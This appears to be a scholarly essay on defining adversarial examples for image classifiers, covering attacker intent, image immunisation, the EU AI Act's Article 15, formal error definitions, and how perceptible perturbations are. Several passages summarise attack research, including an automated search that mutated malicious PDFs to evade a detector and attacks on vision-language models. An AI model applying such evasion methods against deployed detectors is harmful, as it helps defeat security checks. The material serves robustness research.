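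This stops sounding odd if being an attack is a property of what someone does with the file rather than of the file itself, because the two uploads then differ in the way that matters. Gilmer and colleagues' emphasis on who supplied the input fits this case well. The OpenAI wording fits it less well, because the person who sent the photograph again hadn't designed anything. "Designed" does fit the apple, which Goodfellow went looking for, and the phishers' blurred pages. To include pictures that an attacker only found, the definition would have to cover inputs that someone makes or sends in order to cause a mistake. That change seems worthwhile, but it means that a collection of "adversarial images" is a record of what people did with the images.

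Another difficulty is that most published adversarial examples have no victim, because researchers are fooling their own networks. Gilmer and colleagues even use the word "attackers" for people who posted pictures on Twitter, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, that fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app for identifying hot dogs.

The OpenAI definition requires only that the attacker want the network to make a mistake, not that they want to do harm. A researcher meets this condition, and so does someone who shows the app a dog in a costume to trick it. A benchmark that alters 50,000 pictures automatically also qualifies, because the person who wrote the program wanted mistakes, even if they never looked at the pictures. Other wordings are less careful. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* includes the word "malicious", and Gilmer and colleagues, who adopt the OpenAI definition,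 at one point describe adversarial examples as intended to cause harm. Requiring harm would exclude most of the examples in the research literature, so the weaker condition is better. Under it, the word "attack" doesn't imply that anybody did anything wrong.

### When the owner of a picture adds the perturbation

Researchers have also used adversarial perturbations to protect photographs. People can use models that edit pictures from text instructions to turn someone else's photograph into a convincing fake. The owner can add a faint perturbation before posting the picture so that later attempts to edit it go wrong, which researchers call image immunisation. These models produce pictures instead of labels, but the change to the file is of the same kind as one used against a classifier.

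Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, allow each pixel value to change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under 8 steps out of 255. They find the perturbation with 100 rounds of projected gradient descent, the repeated-step method that Mądry and colleagues used against classifiers. When they asked one editing model to make a woman in a protected portrait look like a zombie, it produced a picture of a hallway. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, the protection worked for 79% of edits when they had prepared it for the instruction, and for 65% when they hadn't. Two AI models judged each result, and the protection counted as working only if both agreed that it had. People agreed with the AI judges on 74% of results, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (76%).

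To calculate those percentages, Dong and colleagues needed a definition of success, and they based it on what the person editing the picture wanted. Earlier studies had compared the edited version of a protected picture with the edited version of the original and counted a large difference as a success. Dong and colleagues show that this can mislead. When they gave the instruction "make her a witch", the model added heavy witch make-up to the unprotected photograph. With some earlier protection methods, it added features such as a pointed hat instead. The two results looked very different, but both followed the instruction. Dong and colleagues therefore count a protection as successful only if the result doesn't match the instruction or is too badly spoiled to use. The same reasoning applies to classifiers, where a changed label doesn't show that the attacker achieved their purpose.

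These perturbations make it hard to say who the attacker is. The owner has searched for a change that makes a model fail, which fits the OpenAI definition closely, but Dong and colleagues use "attacker" and "adversary" for the person who wants to edit the picture. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe "adversarial attack-based image immunization" as a defence. They compute a single perturbation that can be added to any picture, then test whether the protection survives JPEG compression and other ways of cleaning a picture. They call those cleaning methods defences too, so they use the same word for adding the perturbation and for removing it.

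The purpose view can deal with this if it assigns the roles within a stated game. The owner is the attacker if the game is about making the editing model work, and the editor is the attacker if it is about keeping the photograph from misuse. These roles don't settle who is in the right. Anyone who wants "attack" to mean something wrongful also has to judge whose purpose is legitimate, and can't use the gradient or the budget to do so.

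Image protection is also arguably the closest match to the case that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find. The owner wants a particular photograph to look the same after protection, and Lee and colleagues chose their budget to limit visible flaws. But even here, invisibility is probably a preference rather than a requirement, since some owners would accept a little grain for better protection.

### One photograph under the EU AI Act

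The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain medical devices and some systems for education, employment or law enforcement. In *Article 15*, paragraph 4 concerns "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The threats it lists include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is almost exactly OpenAI's wording.

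Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret Article 15(4), on robustness, as covering unintentional causes and Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, as covering deliberate ones.

Suppose a clinic uses a high-risk medical device that classifies photographs of moles. A patient sends a photograph through a messaging app, the app recompresses it, and the classifier labels a harmless mole "melanoma". Nobody intended this, so on Nolte and colleagues' reading, Article 15(4) covers it. They give the similar example of a new X-ray machine that presents its images differently from the old one. The provider must make the system "as resilient as possible" to such problems through technical and organisational measures, which may include a backup system.

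Now suppose the patient had wanted a false diagnosis to support an insurance claim, and had tried one compression setting after another until the classifier returned "melanoma". The file is exactly the same, but it is now an input designed to cause a mistake, so it appears to fall under Article 15(5). That paragraph requires the provider's technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and, where appropriate, to include measures to prevent, detect and respond to such inputs. It doesn't mention organisational measures. It also leaves unclear whether a patient whom the clinic has allowed to upload photographs can be an "unauthorised third party", so Article 15(5) may not cover this case.

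The accident comes under Article 15(4), which requires a system to be "as resilient as possible". This is stricter than Article 15(5), which only requires it to be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because providers have more control over faults in their own systems and surroundings than over outsiders' actions. Neither standard is absolute, since the Act allows providers to balance its requirements against each other and allows some risk to remain.

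The provider has both duties and must design the system before anyone sends a photograph, without knowing what senders will want. A sensible provider would prepare for the recompressed file whatever the sender's purpose. That purpose mainly affects which standard applies if the system fails.

The sender's intention could matter more for general-purpose models, such as large vision-language models, because it could determine whether the Act addresses a failure at all. Models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must meet a cybersecurity requirement, but Nolte and colleagues found no matching requirement for robustness. If such a model misread the mole outside any high-risk system, no robustness duty would apply if the cause was accidental. If the cause was deliberate, the cybersecurity requirement would probably apply, because they infer that the "cyberattacks" it covers include the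 attacks listed in Article 15.

EU law doesn't apply this division consistently. The earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate threats, and Nolte and colleagues call the AI Act's split artificial. The two laws also overlap, because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof of meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as it covers them. The split is also fairly new, since a 2020 European Commission white paper listed resilience to attacks under robustness and accuracy. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the AI Act. Article 15 shows that lawmakers can base rules on purpose, but its history gives little reason to think this was necessary.

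Article 15 doesn't bind providers yet, although the Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 15. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as education and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated under Annex I, which include medical devices such as the mole classifier.

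The Omnibus, which the Official Journal of the European Union published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the wording of Article 15 unchanged; its amendments skip from Article 11 to Article 17. However, it added a provision to Article 42 for high-risk systems that fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Those that meet certain conditions in that act now count as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provision doesn't cover robustness, so a provider who uses it still has to deal with accidental failures separately.

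The technical standards that should spell out these duties are also late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore lack a harmonised standard for how well a classifier must cope with a recompressed photograph, whether or not the sender meant to fool it.

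## The view that an attack is an edit that causes an error about what the picture shows

Some researchers call a changed picture adversarial whenever the classifier is wrong about it, however large the change is and whoever made it. On this view, the mole picture is adversarial because the clinic's classifier called a harmless mole a melanoma, whatever the patient intended. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) compared this view with two rivals in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* and argued for it. They still use a budget, but only to measure how much change it takes to produce an error.

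### Three comparisons

In their notation, x is the original picture, x′ is the changed one, h is the classifier and c gives the true label. So h(x′) is the label that the classifier gives the changed picture, and c(x′) is the label it ought to give. Each definition compares h(x′) with something different:

- Prediction-change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's answer on the changed picture differs from its answer on the original.
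- Corrupted-instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer on the changed picture differs from the true label of the original.
- Error-region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer on the changed picture differs from the true label of the changed picture itself.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) traces the prediction-change definition to Szegedy and colleagues. The corrupted-instance definition treats x′ as a damaged copy of a picture, and the classifier should identify what the undamaged picture showed. Mądry and colleagues' fixed-budget problem fits the corrupted-instance definition when y is the true label. The error region is the set of all pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and the attacker tries to change a picture so that it falls in this set.

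All three are still in use. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, lists them under the same names and warns that confusing them has led to contradictions that are only apparent. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball" and the error-region version "exact in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within the budget.

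### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five edits of a cat picture.

| What happens | h(x) | c(x) | h(x′) | c(x′) | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Error-region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise turns a correct "cat" into "dog" | cat | cat | dog | cat | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone repaints the cat as a dog, and the classifier answers "dog" | cat | cat | dog | dog | yes | yes | no |
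| An edit corrects an earlier mistake | dog | cat | cat | cat | yes | no | no |
| Someone repaints the cat as a dog, and the classifier still answers "cat" | cat | cat | cat | dog | no | no | yes |
| The classifier misreads the original and, after a harmless edit, still misreads it | dog | cat | dog | cat | no | yes | yes |

The definitions agree only about the noise, which is the case most papers have in mind.

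If an edit repaints a picture to show a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is right. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions still count the edit as adversarial, because the first compares the new answer with the classifier's answer for the original picture and the second compares it with the original's true label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) argues that such a change shouldn't count, since the true label has changed too.

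The third row could describe a dark photograph of a cat that the classifier labels as a dog until someone brightens it. Only the prediction-change definition counts this correction as an attack.

If the classifier still outputs "cat" after the repainting, it is wrong about the new picture. Only the error-region definition counts this as a mistake, because the output hasn't changed and still matches the original's label. Such a mistake can matter in practice, for example if somebody paints banned content into a harmless picture and a filter that passed the original also passes the new version.

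The last row is a problem for the view that an attack must cause an error, because the classifier was already wrong before the edit. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) also require an error on the changed picture in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, and they accept that a change of zero is already an adversarial perturbation if the classifier misreads the original. This does little harm to a measure of risk, since the error-region risk at a budget of zero is the ordinary error rate. According to Diochnos and colleagues, *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* subtracts that rate to count only the additional errors. A definition of an attack needs a similar correction, and the simplest is to require that the classifier was right about the original.

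Judged by the error-region definition, "changes the output" wrongly counts two of these edits as attacks and misses two real errors. The five cases were chosen to show where the definitions differ, so they don't show how often each case happens.

### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues give two assumptions under which the prediction-change and error-region definitions coincide. The first is that the classifier was right about the original, so h(x) = c(x). The second, which they call "truth proximity", is that the change does not alter the true label, so c(x) = c(x′). Together they make h(x), c(x) and c(x′) the same label, so comparing h(x′) with any of them gives the same result. The corrupted-instance definition needs only the second assumption to match the error-region definition.

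Both assumptions are reasonable for a change of 2 steps per pixel to a picture that the classifier gets right. This probably explains why, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, papers often leave the exact definition implicit.

These assumptions fail more easily for ordinary edits. The first concerns the original picture, so it can fail whatever the edit is. It may fail especially often when people brighten dark photographs or sharpen blurred ones, because a classifier is more likely to have misread the originals.

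The second assumption fails when an edit changes what the picture shows. Cropping a photograph of a cat and a dog can leave only the dog. Retouching can remove the one object that the label names, and an edit by text instruction can replace it. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. If the labels are "ripe tomato" and "unripe tomato", nobody may be able to tell which is right after a black-and-white filter is applied. A mild exposure shift or light recompression normally doesn't change the true label.

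The crop in the four-pixel example changed the label from "cat" to "dog", but the pixel values don't show whether the new label is an error. Someone has to look at the cropped photograph and see whether it still shows a cat.

### A classifier that is never wrong

The strongest argument for the error-region definition is that it gives no adversarial examples for a classifier that always gives the true label. Such a classifier ought to have none, because nobody can fool it. Under the other two definitions it can have many, because it correctly changes its answer whenever an edit turns a cat into a dog.

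Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case. Suppose the task is to say whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit in the set changes the correct answer, so under the corrupted-instance definition, an attacker who can flip a single bit succeeds on every input, even against a classifier that follows the true rule.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) states that classes must lie at least 2ε apart for a classifier to be right about every edit of size up to ε. If a cat picture and a dog picture are closer than that, some picture between them lies within ε of both, and any answer the classifier gives for it is wrong for at least one of the two originals. The handwritten digits that Goodfellow measured meet this condition at an L∞ budget of 0.3.

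The opposite extreme is a classifier that answers "cat" to everything. It never changes its prediction, so it has no adversarial examples under the prediction-change definition. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of robustness certificates that guarantee only that the prediction stays constant. Muthukumar and colleagues similarly describe standard robust accuracy as a measure of stability rather than correctness. They show four altered versions of a photograph of a rose hip, each at an L∞ distance of 240 out of 255 from the original. Three of them, altered by noise, motion blur and colour saturation, still show a rose hip, but the fourth shows something else. A classifier that was stable under changes of that size would label all four "rose hip" and be wrong about the fourth.

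*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) allows the choice of definition to depend on the problem and the guarantee a researcher wants. A researcher who mainly needs consistent answers may well prefer a definition based on stability. But for deciding what counts as an attack, it is hard to accept a definition under which a perfect classifier is vulnerable and a useless one is safe.

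*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) uses the perfect classifier to separate attacks from counterfactual explanations, which look mathematically identical. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have accepted the application with an extra €5,000 of salary and one loan fewer. Finding the closest input with a different answer is the same optimisation problem that attackers solve. If the bank's system would be right to accept the richer applicant, the result is only an explanation. If the applicant gets the loan by claiming to own two more pets, the system has made a mistake, so the change counts as an attack.

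Freiesleben rejects using purpose to distinguish attacks from ordinary edits, arguing that a definition should be "universal, objective, and independent of the agent's intentions". This conflicts with the OpenAI definition, which also covers failed attempts. Freiesleben's test better describes what went wrong with the classifier, but it excludes those attempts.

### How far apart the definitions can be

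Diochnos and colleagues measured the disagreement on a simple learning problem. Each input is a string of bits (0s and 1s). The true rule, called a monotone conjunction, answers "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. The classifier is a rule of the same kind, possibly with a different list. The size of a change is the number of bits flipped, and robustness is the average number of flips an attacker needs.

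Suppose an input consists of six switches. The correct answer is "yes" whenever the first two are on, but the classifier has learned to require all six. When all six are off, the correct answer and the classifier's output are both "no". Changing the classifier's output takes six flips, and so does meeting the corrupted-instance definition. Producing an error takes only two, because turning on the first two switches changes the correct answer to "yes" while the classifier's output stays "no", as with the repainted cat. Averaged over all 64 possible inputs, it takes about 3.0 flips to change the classifier's output, 2.5 to meet the corrupted-instance definition and 1.1 to produce an error.

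In general, prediction-change robustness is half the length of the classifier's list, plus a term that is tiny for long lists, and doesn't depend on the true rule. Corrupted-instance robustness also grows with the length of the classifier's list. Error-region robustness depends on whichever is shorter, the classifier's list or the true rule's, and is infinite if the two lists match.

The experiments used 100 switches. One learning algorithm starts with all 100 on its list and crosses off any switch that is off in a "yes" example. When the true list has 20 switches, fewer than one in a million random settings of the switches is a "yes", so the 7,232 training examples almost never included one and the algorithm kept its full list. Its error rate was still below 0.01%, because "no" is nearly always correct. An attacker needed about 50 flips on average under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance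 definitions, but only about 10 under the error-region definition.

The gap between the measures depends on the classifier. A second algorithm learned lists of at most eight switches. When the true list had between 20 and 99 switches, the three measures gave nearly the same values for this algorithm. When the true list had eight or fewer, the algorithm found it exactly, so it made no errors and its error-region robustness was infinite. The prediction-change formula still gives about four flips for an error-free rule with eight switches.

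Diochnos and colleagues prove that the definitions can differ fivefold, but random strings of bits are very unlike photographs, so the result doesn't show how much the definitions differ on pictures. Classifiers don't look safe even when only real errors count. The researchers also prove that for any classifier with a 1% error rate on random strings of 10,000 bits, an attacker who can flip about 117 bits in each string can raise the error rate to 50%.

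### What has to stay the same

In the conference talk *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, Evans (2018) offered a version from computer security. Under this "oracle" definition, an input is adversarial if the classifier gives it the label the attacker wants and the input keeps the behaviour that people care about. It needn't resemble the original in any other way.

Evans's main example was malicious PDFs, whose behaviour a computer can check. Evans and two colleagues wrote a program that randomly deleted, replaced or inserted parts of such a file, taking the new parts from harmless PDFs. It opened each variant in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on a virtual machine and rejected those that no longer did anything malicious. Among the rest, it favoured those that the detector scored as less suspicious and changed them again. For 162 of the 500 files, one particular insertion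 was enough to evade the detector. Biggio and colleagues had used a maximum distance partly to keep a file working, but running the file checks this directly, so no distance limit is needed.

For pictures, the behaviour that matters is what people see. Repainting a cat changes what people see, so Evans's definition excludes it whatever the classifier answers. Muthukumar and colleagues' definition also excludes it, because it requires the true label to stay the same. But one person might edit a banned picture until a filter passes it, while another paints the banned content into a harmless picture. They could end up with the same file and the same error, yet, oddly, only the first person's file would count as adversarial. The error-region definition treats both files alike, which seems right if the question is whether the filter failed.

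### Pictures with no original

The formula h(x′) ≠ c(x′) has no term for the original, so it also works for a picture that never had one. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that the classifier labels differently from an "oracle", which in practice is human judgement. Under its definitions, examples made by small changes are a subset of these. It excludes images that look unrealistic to people, but *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) includes them if people can recognise what they show.

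Song and colleagues trained a generative model to draw digits and searched for drawings that a classifier misclassified. One classifier they tested had been proven to misclassify at most 5.8% of digits when each pixel changed by up to 0.1. People confirmed that 88.8% of the drawings it misclassified showed the intended digit. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only small changes to existing pictures.

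*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) sets out rules for a contest based on this idea. Defenders submit a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or declines to answer. Attackers can inspect all of its code and send it any picture they like. A single confident mistake breaks the defence, but it counts only if at least three human judges all agree that the picture obviously shows a bird or obviously shows a bicycle. The object must also be complete, unobstructed and large, and defenders can appeal. To stop a classifier from refusing every picture, the rules require it to answer correctly on 80% of a set of ordinary ones.

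Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited entries for a warm-up round with fixed attacks. According to the copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, in April 2020 the organisers were checking a claimed solution to the warm-up and still preparing the full contest.

The unrestricted definition doesn't require an original image to compare against, so it can't separate an attack from an ordinary error. An unedited photograph of a bird qualifies if the classifier confidently labels it a bicycle, even if nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Brown and colleagues don't mind this, since they want classifiers that avoid all confident mistakes, including accidental ones. But a digital image attack needs at least an edit and an error that wasn't there before the edit.

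### When nobody has recorded the true label

The main objection to the error-region definition is that it is hard to measure in practice, because datasets record the true label of the original image but not its true label after a crop or a repaint. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* calls the definition "typically not measurable" and therefore adopts the corrupted-instance definition. Liu does the same. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the error-region definition but concede that measuring it requires labels from outside the training set.

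Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining an adversarial example is a separate question from estimating how many there are. A researcher can keep the error-region definition and still reuse the original labels when only small edits are allowed. That doesn't help with ordinary edits that change what a picture shows, which are the cases where the definitions disagree.

Some researchers choose tasks in which anyone can work out the right answer. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and its label is the sphere it lies on. If a changed point is still on either sphere, its correct label is clear. Evans's virtual machine provides a similar check for PDFs, but there is no such test for photographs.

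Balcan and colleagues show that a method can sometimes guarantee a correct answer without a new label. The method considers every rule of a chosen kind that fits the training data. If the true rule is of that kind and all of these rules give a changed input the same label, that label must be right. In the switch problem, suppose one training example had only the first two switches on and its label was "yes". Then the true list can't include any other switch, so every string with those two on is a "yes", even if nobody has labelled it. For photographs, researchers don't know of a set of rules that certainly includes the true one, so the guarantee rests on an assumption they can't check.

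Muthukumar and colleagues instead estimate which changes would alter the true label. They draw lines from each picture towards training pictures with other labels, then measure how far a change moves the picture along any of them. On ImageNet photographs, noise, blur and compression scored low even when their norms were large, while changes that altered the label scored high. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes that a classifier should keep its answer constant around a picture only as far as the best possible predictor does. Nobody has that predictor, so the paper offers a substitute calculated from data.

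The most direct reply is to ask people what the changed picture shows. Song and colleagues had five workers label each image and took the majority vote. On ordinary handwritten digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the recorded labels. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) used three workers for each of 4,800 generated pictures, mostly of scenes, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended label. The match was 99.7% for pictures altered with fine noise and 98.7% for those with coarser changes of style.

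These results show that labelling changed pictures is feasible, though the second case took 14,400 individual judgements. However, the pictures were fairly easy to label. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces partly because workers would find them less ambiguous, and Brown and colleagues throw out any picture on which the judges disagree. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label, because experts dispute it or because the picture is too unrealistic, and the error-region definition does not cover those inputs.

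In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) use the error-region definition and measure how uncertain a picture's label is instead of discarding the picture. Their score is 1 minus the share of people who chose the assigned label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If six people out of ten see a cat and four see a dog, a picture labelled "cat" scores 0.8. A score of 1 means another label is as popular as the assigned one, and 2 means everyone chose the same other label.

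## Whether the size or visibility of a change separates attacks from edits

Asking several people what each edited picture shows is slow, and they sometimes disagree. A rule based on the size of the change would be much easier to apply. The best-known attacks change each pixel's value by a few steps, while a filter or a crop usually changes a picture visibly, which can suggest that attacks are tiny and edits are large.

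### Half a stop and one pixel

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, describe 8 steps out of 255 as the typical L∞ budget, the most that any pixel value may change. Brightening a slightly dark photograph by half a stop, a modest correction, goes well beyond that. Half a stop multiplies the light by the square root of 2, about 1.41. On a display with a gamma of 2.2, light is proportional to the stored value raised to the power 2.2, so the stored value rises by a factor of 1.41^(1/2.2), about 1.17. A mid-grey pixel goes from 128 to about 150, a change of 22 steps. The largest change is 37 steps, for values near 218, which rise to 255. A photographer could brighten a picture with a full range of tones by only about a tenth of a stop before some values changed by more than 8 steps.

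Moving a picture sideways produces even larger numbers, though people hardly see the difference. If a photograph shows a white fence (value 230) in front of a dark hedge (value 40), a shift of one pixel changes the values along the fence's edges by 190 steps. If those edges account for a tenth of the 150,528 values, they alone give an L2 norm of about 23,300, compared with about 3,100 for an attack that moves every value by the full 8 steps. In the extreme case, shifting a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, by one pixel changes every value by 255. This is the largest possible change under any norm, yet the result is still a pattern of stripes.

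In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) tested how well people notice such shifts. They showed 30 people pairs of crops from ordinary photographs, side by side, and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "the same" for 93.3% of identical pairs, 80.7% of pairs that differed by a one-pixel shift, 56% at two pixels, and 10% at nine. The participants knew that some pictures might be shifted, so people who aren't looking for a shift would probably notice even less.

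### Equal distances, unequal pictures

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a figure by Wang and Bovik in which the altered copies of a picture are all the same L2 distance from the original, yet some look much more different than others. Choosing another distance limit ε doesn't solve this, because at a given distance some pictures look obviously changed while others take a long time to tell from the original. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they have to look and whether they have reason to search for differences.

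Goodfellow argued against L2 using handwritten digits, which show a similar problem. The table gives the closest pair of different digits under each norm, followed by a 4 and a noisy copy of it. It includes L1, the sum of all the changes, and uses pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Pair | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7, closest in L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 9, closest in L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
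| 4 and 9, closest in L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L∞ | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Under L0 and L1, the noisy copy is further from the original than the two different digits in any of the four pairs are from each other. The L2 distances are wrong in the same way for three of the pairs, and only the L∞ distances are correct for all four. Goodfellow cautions that L0 and L1 can work better on other examples.

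These digits came from existing data, but Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, deliberately looked for small changes that would mislead people. They recruited 399 people online and showed each person 25 pictures, with ten possible labels. One group saw unaltered pictures. A second saw pictures altered to fool a network but not people, and a third saw pictures altered by a similar amount, but to fool both. No one saw more than one version of a picture, so nobody could compare an altered picture with its original.

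For the L0 test, a team member edited digits by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. For the other two norms, the researchers used small colour photographs and a gradient search. For the second group, they steered the search towards pictures that resembled the original, and for the third, they steered it away from such pictures. The table shows how often people gave the original's correct label.

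| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 per value | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The clearest result is for digits, where changing about one pixel in twenty can leave a digit readable or turn it into another digit, depending on which pixels change. The results for photographs are harder to apply to current research because the changes were large. A limit of 0.1 is about 25 steps, three times the usual 8, and an L2 distance of 6 is more than three times what an 8-step change to every value would give on pictures of that size. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people with lower limits. They have shown that limiting a norm can fail to preserve what a picture shows, but not that this happens at 8 steps.

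### What people notice

A change can be visible without changing the label. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people photographs of birds, some unaltered and others altered by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps, and asked whether each one had been altered. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted more than 80% of the pictures altered by up to 8 steps. Requiring attacks to be invisible would therefore exclude much of the research that uses the typical budget.

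Other studies differ on how large a change must be before people notice it. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people identified only 27.4% of altered pictures at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested a method for protecting photographs of faces, and volunteers picked out the altered picture 88.3% of the time at 16 and 35% at 4. The tasks differed, which may explain part of the gap. Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw examples of perturbed and clean pictures first, then saw each bird in all five versions.

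The pattern of the change affects visibility too. *Pushing the Frontier* also compared four attack methods at the same budget of 16. Ten people each looked at 40 pictures and chose the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They chose 84% of the pictures made by one method and only about 30% of those made by each of two others, so two changes with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility. Because all 40 pictures were perturbed, these percentages only rank the methods and don't show how often people would notice each one.

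### Attacks that anyone can see

Some attacks concentrate the change in one place. In the four-pixel picture from earlier, raising only the last pixel by 7 gives "dog" a score of 251 against 250 for "cat", so the label changes. Attackers have also fooled real networks by changing a single pixel. In a small picture, the changed pixel can appear as an odd-coloured dot.

A patch attack replaces or alters one region and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. *IAP* (2025) tested whether 28 people with a background in machine learning could tell patched pictures from clean ones. They identified 94.5% of the patched pictures made with a standard method, but only 4.2% of those made with a method designed to hide the patch. Both methods produce patch attacks, so visibility isn't part of what makes a patch an attack.

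Geometric attacks rotate, shift or smoothly bend the picture. In examples from Sharif and colleagues, slight transformations of this kind led a network to label a small photograph of a horse "truck" and one of a dog "cat". At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed in each picture, and at least one value changed by 87% of its range, yet the pictures still look much like the originals. A stronger bend would be obvious, but no norm limit marks the point at which people start to notice.

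*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on visible attacks. It tested six methods that recolour pictures or rework them with a generative model, with no limit on pixel changes, against a network trained to resist small perturbations. The study had 346 people rate real and altered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). A method counted as imperceptible if the average rating of its pictures was within 0.2 of the average for real ones. All six fell well outside that margin.

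The most successful method, which recolours parts of the picture, fooled the hardened network on 92% of photographs. Its pictures had an average rating of −1.69, compared with 1.03 for the real ones. The method that was hardest to notice fooled the network on only 8%, and even its pictures averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real ones. Fazlija and colleagues nevertheless include imperceptibility in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. By that standard, none of these methods has been shown to produce one, not even the most successful. This seems a good reason to measure visibility separately instead of including it in the definition.

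Visible changes are also common in photographs that nobody meant as attacks. Fazlija and colleagues needed unmodified pictures from ImageNet, and began with the three in each of the dataset's 1,000 categories that were easiest for the network to classify. In 553 categories they had to crop or replace pictures, or drop the category. The reasons included watermarks, coloured borders, filters and collages, although some pictures were just too small.

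### Comparing features instead of pixels

If pixel norms match human vision poorly, the size rule might still work with a better measure of distance. The most widely used candidate is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It passes both pictures through a neural network, usually one trained to classify images, and records the network's internal responses, or features. It then combines the differences between the features into a single score, using weights fitted to human judgements.

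*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tests for image-similarity measures. In one, people see a reference picture and two distorted copies and choose the copy that looks closer to the reference. In the other, they say whether a distorted copy looks any different from the reference. People aren't fully consistent in their choices, which limits scores on the first test to 83%, while guessing would score about 50%. In Ghildyal and Liu's comparison, L2 agreed with people 62.9% of the time and LPIPS 69.8%, so LPIPS closes about a third of the gap between L2 and the 83% limit.

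SSIM, an older measure that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, scored only 63.1%. Sharif and colleagues show that it can badly misjudge similarity. On its scale, where 1 means identical, the slightly transformed horse scored 0.36 against the original. A portrait of the actress Judi Dench scored 0.95 against a version with Daniel Craig's face, but only 0.87 against a noisy copy of itself.

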